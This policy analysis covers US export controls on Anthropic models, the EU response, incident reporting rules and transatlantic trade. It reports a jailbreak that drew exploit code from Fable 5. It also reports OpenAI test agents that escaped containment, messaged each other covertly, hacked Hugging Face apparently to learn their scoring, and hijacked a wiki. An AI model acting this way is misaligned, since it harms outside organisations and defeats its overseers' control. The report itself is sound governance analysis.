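Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations let the department tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it needs a license for a particular export. Such a notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the Anthropic order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

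The regulations cover technology as well as goods. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, the law can treat this as an export to France. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it is how an export rule could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

The rule probably does not extend to customers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and customers who query Fable 5 never see the model's weights, which stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In 2016 the department said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

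The government's best reply is that enough access eventually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay disputes this because engineers can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't count sharing the finished program as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. But that argument would directly justify blocking only those answers. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers.

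The letter also relied, oddly, on a provision about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to all foreigners, including those from NATO allies, and did not explain what military intelligence use it had in mind. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover such use.

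The legal basis therefore looks weak, but this gives Europeans little protection. Anthropic obeyed within hours. Another company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A court would have to act very quickly to help a foreign agency that needs a model during a cyberattack.

### What the government feared

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

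The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but it named the models, so other testers could check the result.

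Politics may also have played a part. In February, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, and the administration's allies have denied that the feud influenced the June order, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking skills. That is hard to reconcile with a purely technical motive, though it doesn't prove a political one.

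Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On 26 June Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter named them in an annex and covered "their foreign national employees", as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported. Anthropic could apply these terms much more easily than the original order because it only had to know which organization a user worked for.

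| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 in the United States | Mythos 5 at ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Approved partners | Offer of Mythos access under negotiation |
| 12 June | Disabled | Disabled | Unavailable |
| 26 June | Disabled | Organizations in the annex | Unavailable |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Approved organizations | Unavailable |
| 10 September | On general release | Approved organizations | Commission confirms testing |

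### The appeal at Evian and the argument for sovereignty

The Commission's first response was restrained. On 14 June it said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, then called for cooperation and said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). She added that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (China Daily, 2026).

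Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took the same two-sided approach at the G7 summit in Evian, France. On 17 June she told leaders and technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that the US and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and compared them with aviation safety, saying "We test planes before flying them" (Payne and Brice). At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron looked for a way to give Europeans access through "trusted partners".

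Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Attal and many others wanted more technological sovereignty, so that Europe could rely on technology that no foreign government can turn off. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued instead that Europe was better off without models whose safeguards were so weak.

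The case for sovereignty is strongest in cyber defense. If attackers have a model that finds software flaws quickly, hospitals and power companies need a comparable one, and they can't wait for the US government to decide whether they may use it. For most other work, the ban did little harm. AI Frontiers observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and had similar abilities, and that open models were only months behind. It also correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the order kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the company's own models.

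The Commission estimates that building a European equivalent would require hundreds of billions of euros in investment. Meta is spending more on capital investment this year than Germany's entire defense budget, yet its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* considers full sovereignty unachievable and expects Europe to move national security data to its own systems while businesses keep using American ones.

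A successful European model would give European defenders a supplier that Washington could not easily cut off, but it would not stop criminals from using American or Chinese models against them. Europe would still need access to those models to find out what they can do.

### The Commission's action plan

On 7 July the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains nine actions and no new legislation. The Commission had been under pressure to produce a plan since April, and the American controls made it more urgent, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new Action Plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The plan warns that Europe may remain a vulnerable user of models that "others can suddenly switch off".

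The most promising action is a European evaluation capacity, planned for 2027. Most of the leading organizations that test models before release are outside the EU, and the Commission wants to fund one inside it. This organization must cover cybersecurity and could also look at biological risks. It would carry out the kind of independent evaluation that the Code of Practice requires developers to arrange, but it would not certify models. Developers would pass its reports on to the AI Office.

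This could partly solve the timing problem in the AI Act, whose powers over a model are weakest before launch. If an American developer chose the European evaluator, European experts would see the model early without the AI Office having to demand access. But the developer could choose an American or British evaluator instead, so the European one would have to be good enough to attract business.

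The plan's answer to the June ban is weaker. By the end of 2026 the Commission and ENISA are to write a "Blueprint" for access to models with advanced hacking capabilities. It will set out which European organizations should qualify, how they should protect the model, and how developers could tell the EU early about planned limited releases. It will also include emergency measures in case a developer or foreign government withdraws access. But the Blueprint creates no duties for developers, and no European guidance can override an American export control. The plan also proposes that EU countries might buy access jointly, but a contract would not excuse Anthropic from obeying the US Commerce Department.

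ENISA and the Commission's research center also plan a secure platform where public bodies and infrastructure operators can try out AI for cyber defense. Participants must bring their own access to the models, so the platform won't help anyone whom a developer or the White House has excluded. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, described the plan as mostly recommendations that depend on negotiated access. That criticism is fair for the Blueprint and the platform, but it applies less to the evaluation capacity, which would give Europe its own testers whatever Washington did.

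In the plan, the Commission promises to work on model evaluation through the G7 and the International Network, both of which include the United States, and to strengthen exchanges with NATO. But the plan's section on international partners does not name the United States.

### ENISA gets the model

When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still working with the US government on restoring Mythos 5 to international partners. Ten weeks later, on 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it "following our constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

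The export controls account for only 18 of the 101 days between the first report of the offer and that confirmation. The talks on secure access must explain some of the rest, and American approval may explain some too, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic has published enough to show how much each contributed. ENISA waited only about a week for access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September with a warning about its hacking abilities, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

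ENISA's access is also limited. It did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and nobody has said which safeguards were switched on in the version it is testing. Tests of a heavily safeguarded version might reveal little about what the model could do if someone stole it.

Anthropic gave ENISA access by agreement, and ENISA cannot enforce the AI Act, so The Next Web overstates the law's role when it presents ENISA's tests as an early example of the Act at work. The AI Office might have a stronger claim to access. Fable 5 has been available in Europe since July and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the office could argue that its power to evaluate Fable extends to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. If that argument succeeded, the office would still have to meet the Act's conditions for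 an evaluation, but it would not need Anthropic's agreement.

### Does Washington now share Europe's concern?

There is evidence of common ground between the US and the EU. An administration that had told Europe not to regulate AI too heavily shut off a leading American product because of a hacking risk that the EU's Code also covers. Before the models returned, Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. European regulators want much the same things. White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, also found similarities between the Commission's plan and the president's June order on voluntary testing.

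Von der Leyen's praise is weaker evidence, because she was asking the Americans for access at the same lunch, which gave her a strong reason to be polite.

The order was a strange way to make a dangerous model safe, because it restricted access by nationality. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while denying an ENISA analyst access to Mythos 5. It protected the public from misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality and so had to cut off Americans too. AI Frontiers suggests that the government may have wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and used export controls because they were available. If so, officials' concern was closer to Europe's than the text of their order implies, but they lacked a proper legal tool to act on it.

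The order also gave Europe no standard to adopt. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. The AI Office and CAISI could usefully test a scale like this on past cases before they have to agree about a new case.

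### Would Europe rely on American tests?

The White House gave its allies no warning and no special treatment. Britain asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). EU officials raised the ban in Washington in late June, but only American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 that week. In July the Dutch MEP Dirk Gotink said at a hearing with Anthropic that the transatlantic partnership was "not as solid as we always expected it".

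This damage is limited. The ban was short, and Europeans regained access to the public model on the same day as Americans. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, and the German Marshall Fund found that trust between the two sides' cyber specialists remained strong. The Commission also kept asking for American models throughout, which suggests it had not given up on them.

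Relying on American test results is harder to defend after June, because it isn't clear that the US based its decisions on them. Anthropic reports that CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department banned a model even though its own testing center thought highly of the original safeguards, though CAISI may have reached that view only after the ban. Either way, a European regulator would want to see the evidence as well as the American decision. Europe's plan for its own evaluators is therefore sensible, and it need not weaken cooperation, since two competent testers can check each other's work.

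The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls, linked to the cybersecurity agreement that the US and EU have promised to pursue. Commerce could take a smaller step without a new forum. It could name the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in advance as bodies that keep their access if it restricts a model again, as it named American organizations in the June annex. It would be hard to object on security grounds, because a French employee of one of the American organizations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, while ENISA was still waiting.

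## The Hugging Face break-in and the reporting of serious incidents

In July 2026, about two weeks after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts other developers' models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.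 They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

Other organizations soon disclosed similar failures. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents at Anthropic, whose models compromised three outside organizations, and at Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) adds incidents at Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. The AI Act and SB 53 put their reporting duties on developers, so a government tester such as the AI Security Institute has no duty under either law to report that it lost control of a model.

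### Who was told, and when

OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A stricter reporting deadline would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in.

| Recipient | Public record | Duty to report |
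|---|---|---|
| US law enforcement | Hugging Face had reported the intrusion by 16 July | None specific to AI |
| EU AI Office | OpenAI told the Commission before its public announcement of 21 July | Article 55 of the AI Act, if the Act covers the test |
| CAISI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Silent on whether OpenAI told them | None specific to AI developers |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Silent; state law keeps such reports confidential | SB 53, if the agents deceived OpenAI |
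| Cyber authorities in EU member states | Silent | Article 55, "as appropriate"; separate EU rules for some victims |

Although one American company's models attacked another American company, the clearest evidence that the developer informed a regulator comes from Brussels. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before going public, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. OpenAI treated its notice as a report under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It gave that notice before 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to fine developers.

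OpenAI may well have warned CAISI too, since the two have a testing agreement, but no federal law required it to. A 2022 federal statute on cyber incidents puts the duty to report on the victims of attacks on critical infrastructure. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive also puts the duty on the victim, giving companies in the sectors it covers 24 hours to send an early warning to their national authority.

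SB 53 may not have required a report to California. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, none of which the companies reported. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Agents that set up an unsanctioned message board might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the agents used a channel it had failed to close, without deceiving anyone, or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

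Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incidents with the names removed. Readers will probably recognize this incident if the summary includes it.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the test was internal. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters considers this a structural gap, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He says aviation handles the problem better, since independent accident investigators look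 into test flights as well as ordinary ones.

One reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was a released product available in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology companies, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. This is a good argument for that model. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. The answer may therefore depend on how much of the attack GPT-5.6 Sol carried out.

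Another reply is that the exemption does not protect testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how this limit applies when a model escapes from a closed test and reaches real systems. The argument is difficult to make because the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

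The Code of Practice gives the Commission a better argument. Signatories, including OpenAI, promise to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, that lifecycle begins when the main training run starts, and later versions built from the same run count as the same model. If OpenAI's research model shared a training run with a product on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the Act already covered the research model. OpenAI's public accounts, as reported, don't establish whether it did. If the model had its own training run and never went on sale, the Code would be little help, because a voluntary code can't override an exemption in the Act it implements.

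Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. That seems the safer reading, because this break-in involved a released model and the next one may not.

Even without the exemption, the definition of a serious incident is hard to apply. Article 3(49) covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of these terms are vague. Stolen credentials at a software platform don't obviously fit any of these categories, although the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

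The European and Californian rules therefore have different gaps. If agents built on an unreleased research model broke into a hospital's computers and a patient died, California would require a report, because SB 53 covers internal use and deaths from loss of control, but the AI Act might not. If agents built on a product sold in both the EU and California broke into the same hospital and permanently shut down its systems without hurting anyone, the AI Act would very likely require a report, but SB 53 might not. In either case, a developer that reported only what each law clearly required could leave one regulator uninformed.

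### Incidents that outsiders found

Two other OpenAI incidents show how much reporting depends on the developer's interpretation of the rules. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It said it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly.

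In the other case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, while The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report and would not say when it arrived. If there was a report, its date matters, because Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" and the takeover happened in the spring.

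Outside researchers found the wiki too. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for faster reporting, which should help with incidents it notices. The AI Office can also hear from other people. It has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's emergency office must also accept incident reports from the public.

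These channels would be more useful if they were connected. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were, while OpenAI had logs that could identify them. A regulator with Hugging Face's report could have asked every frontier developer that day to check its own tests.

### Questions from Brussels and a lawsuit in California

Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Stan, writing in Axios, dated them to 1 September, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them in August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

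The Commission then turned to the incidents themselves. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic handed over voluntarily to be insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information. The requests covered, among other subjects, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

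In November the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

It is unclear whether the November questions were formal requests under Article 91, which carry fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Uuk's summary describes them as a request for additional information and gives no legal basis. In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies, which suggests that the requests were formal. Even a formal request is only a way to gather facts, and as of early December the Commission had not announced an investigation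 of either company.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the Commission wouldn't need to prove that OpenAI had reported too little or too late. It would still have to show that the exemption for testing didn't apply, so a case against OpenAI or Anthropic could settle what the exemption covers.

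California went to court first, suing OpenAI on 16 November and alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state and the Commission are now asking similar questions about the same events. California may obtain internal documents through the lawsuit, and the Commission can demand them under the AI Act. Without an arrangement for exchanging confidential evidence, each could hold evidence that the other lacks.

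### What a shared reporting channel would take

A shared channel needs a definition of an incident that doesn't depend on whether the model is on sale or whether anyone has been hurt. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States and most EU countries, has a definition that comes close. Adopted in 2024, it covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, which includes harm during testing. A separate category, the AI hazard, covers events that could plausibly lead to harm.

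The OECD's public incident monitor has already applied these terms to the Hugging Face case. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the break-in by its effect on the company's infrastructure, even though the break-in began in a test. The entry has little authority, since an AI wrote it and the OECD states that it doesn't represent official views. But it shows that the definition can be applied to a case that has divided lawyers in Europe.

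Regulators could add a simple rule that developers of frontier models must report whenever one of their models enters or takes over someone else's computer system without permission, even if it does no damage. This would cover the incidents at Hugging Face and the three organizations that Anthropic's models compromised, and probably the wiki incident. The RubyGems case would remain arguable, because OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what the agents did there.

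The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Governments can use it without changing their laws. The European Commission has said it wants its approach to align with this framework, though it said so in guidance on high-risk AI systems, which have separate reporting rules. It could also align reporting for frontier models by revising the template it issued in November 2025. The common form suggested earlier could use the OECD's terms to avoid looking like a European form.

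The OECD framework standardizes how incidents are described. It neither requires anyone to report an incident nor gives governments a way to send each other confidential files, so regulators would still need their own arrangements for both.

Differing deadlines are less of an obstacle, since a developer can report to every regulator by the earliest deadline. The first notice could be short, with details to follow. Regulators would have to agree not to treat an incomplete first notice as misleading, or lawyers would advise companies to wait.

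#### Exchanging confidential reports

Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential reports with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement. Each exchange must also be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements.

CAISI does not fit this wording well as a recipient because it tests models and is not a regulator. Its parent, the Commerce Department, regulates exports, so an arrangement between the Commission and the department would fit better. The arrangement could then name CAISI as the office that receives the reports.

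Sharing information from the US with the EU would be harder, because California may send incident reports only to American bodies. Before sending one, the state must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. If California sent a report to the federal government, the federal Trade Secrets Act would restrict what officials could pass on to the EU. The act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets unless another law authorizes them to.

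The developer's consent would remove much of this difficulty. When American and European antitrust officials review the same merger, they routinely ask the companies to waive confidentiality so that the two agencies can discuss the case. A frontier developer could sign a similar waiver in advance, covering incidents that affect people or computers in both the US and the EU. California might still want to amend SB 53 before its staff spoke to the AI Office. In the meantime, the developer could authorize the AI Office to discuss its European report with American officials.

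### Is this the easiest place to start?

There is a good case for US-EU cooperation on reporting serious incidents. When agents break into a company's systems, officials can see that something has gone wrong without agreeing on a benchmark or a capability threshold, and each side can keep its own rules. Incidents also cross borders. According to Uuk, Virkkunen made this point in November about the Hugging Face hack, which she expects to recur in some form.

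Reporting duties have also spread quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Three US states have since passed their own, but the federal government has not. At an event in August, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued that voluntary reporting had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, with government powers to investigate serious incidents. Congress has not acted on this, so for now the federal government would depend on reports from companies and states.

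Companies probably fear liability most. A frank report to one regulator could become evidence for another, or for a plaintiff. Besides California's case, OpenAI faces a private lawsuit that asks a court to stop its agents from hacking again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit without merit. In Europe, the law on who pays for harm during testing is also unsettled, and the EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules.

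The Commission tries to reassure developers by stating in its template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This doesn't stop a court from using the facts in the report. American aviation law goes further and bars the use of the national accident investigators' reports in suits for damages. Legislatures could protect AI incident reports in the same way, but they should leave plaintiffs free to prove the facts by other means so that a company can't escape liability for a dangerous test by reporting it promptly.

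Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. LawAI's analysis of Germany's new AI Security Institute suggests that the institute share only general findings with regulators and leave out anything specific to one developer. Regulators could exchange most lessons from past incidents this way. It would not work during an attack, when officials most need to know who the developer is, because only the developer can switch the agents off.

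National security is the objection most likely to stop Washington from sharing incident reports. A full report might describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or reveal how well a new model can hack. American officials classified the rules of their own testing framework, so they will not readily send such a report abroad, and the Commission can't make them. An urgent notice needs to give only the developer's name, the time, the kind of system affected and whether the attack is still going on. Hugging Face put most of that in a public blog post, though not the developer's name.

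## The 2025 trade deal and mutual recognition as a route to agreement

American and European officials negotiate much more about tariffs than about AI safety. On 27 July 2025, President Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on the outline of a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland. The written version, the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), includes a promise to pursue mutual recognition on cybersecurity. The German Marshall Fund wants to use that promise as a basis for cooperation on frontier AI. But American officials have also used trade to press the EU to soften its technology laws, so the same negotiations could weaken the rules that cooperation is supposed to support.

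### What the Turnberry deal promises

In the 19-point statement of 21 August 2025, the United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most EU goods at 15 percent, and the EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, so that the technology does not leak to rivals.

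In point 17, both sides commit to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirms that it will not adopt network usage fees, which would charge large online services for the traffic they send over telecom networks. The point doesn't mention the AI Act or the EU's platform laws. The omission was probably deliberate, because elsewhere in the statement the EU promises to ease other laws by name, including those on deforestation and corporate supply chains. But the two sides didn't define "unjustified", so American negotiators can argue that it covers almost any EU digital law.

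In point 13, the two sides "will commit to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity". Read literally, this is only a promise to commit later. The same point confirms an existing arrangement under which American testing bodies can certify radio equipment against EU requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

The 2025 deal is not legally binding (German Marshall Fund, 2025). The EU was slow to pass the tariff cuts it had promised, and Trump threatened a 25 percent tariff on European cars and trucks. EU negotiators reached a compromise in May 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU moves closer to 'balanced' transatlantic trade deal with US*, 2026), and the European Parliament approved it in June by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, 2026). Parliament had insisted on an expiry date and a clause for suspending the cuts, which its *Agreement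 reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing* (European Parliament, 2026) presents as substantial improvements.

The cybersecurity agreement has made much less progress. In May 2026 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wrote of an "urgent need to start working" on it. A month later, its paper *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) still asked the two governments to launch the work and warned that wider trade and digital talks might absorb it. As of early December, neither side appears to have announced formal negotiations.

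The tariff half of the deal is unsettled too. The US Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs, and the administration has been rebuilding them under other laws. On 25 November 2026 it proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, because it believes subsidized factories there produce too much (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). The proposed rate for EU goods is 15 percent, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, 2026, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*). That matches the Turnberry ceiling, but the Commission still told Washington to keep to the ceiling (Gaveas, 2026, *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*), presumably because a new duty on top of existing ones could exceed it.

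### Which European rules has Washington attacked?

Most of the American pressure concerns two EU laws from 2022. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms can favor their own services, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. American officials also object to EU antitrust fines and to national taxes on digital services.

Their main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Trump threatened to use it in September 2025, two weeks after the joint statement, when the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion in an antitrust case (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions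 on European service companies and named possible targets, including the French model developer Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The complaint concerned EU rules on digital commerce, not AI safety.

The same month, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of censoring Americans. Four worked for groups that campaign against online hate or disinformation. The fifth was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner. American officials complained about his role in the DSA, though he had also been responsible for the AI Act.

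In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day Trump announced that the United States would investigate the "practice of 'ROBBING' American Companies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). An announcement on social media doesn't start a Section 301 case. TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) explains that the Trade Representative would generally have to publish a notice, define the scope and take comments before deciding on any tariffs. It adds that those tariffs could fall on physical goods unrelated to the digital dispute. The November proposal came from a separate investigation into factory overcapacity.

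By October, Washington was explicitly linking tariffs to regulation. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner, quoted a Politico report that Washington had again refused to lower tariffs on EU steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. Politico's two sources said the Commission had passed this message on to the member states.

The US has not cited the AI Act's rules for frontier models in any of these threats, investigations or visa bans. The clearest American objection to those rules came in April 2025, before the trade deal, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. The EU has since postponed some of the AI Act's other deadlines, but the frontier rules took effect on schedule. Describing a single American campaign against "EU tech rules" therefore overstates how contested the frontier rules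 have been so far.

That could change quickly. In July, Trump complained about European fines on American companies in general, and nearly every company that the AI Office might fine under the frontier rules is American. If the Commission opens the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that it is reportedly preparing, the White House could easily add the AI Act to its complaints.

### How drug inspectors learned to rely on each other

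The EU-US agreement on inspecting drug factories is the best precedent for mutual recognition in a field where mistakes can kill people. Regulators on both sides check that manufacturers keep production clean, test their ingredients and keep honest records. Without the agreement, a factory in Ireland that sells to both markets may have to host Irish and American inspectors who look for much the same problems.

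The US and the EU first tried to end this duplication in 1998. They signed a mutual recognition agreement on 18 May, and it entered into force on 1 December. It had separate annexes for six sectors, including telecommunications equipment and drug manufacturing. The drug annex gave regulators three years to decide whether each other's inspection systems were equivalent. They had not finished by the end of 2001, and the annex had no practical effect for the next 16 years.

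One difficulty was that the EU had no single drug inspectorate, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to judge the authorities of 15 member states. Ten more countries joined the EU in 2004. The FDA also had limited reason to hurry while it could send its own inspectors.

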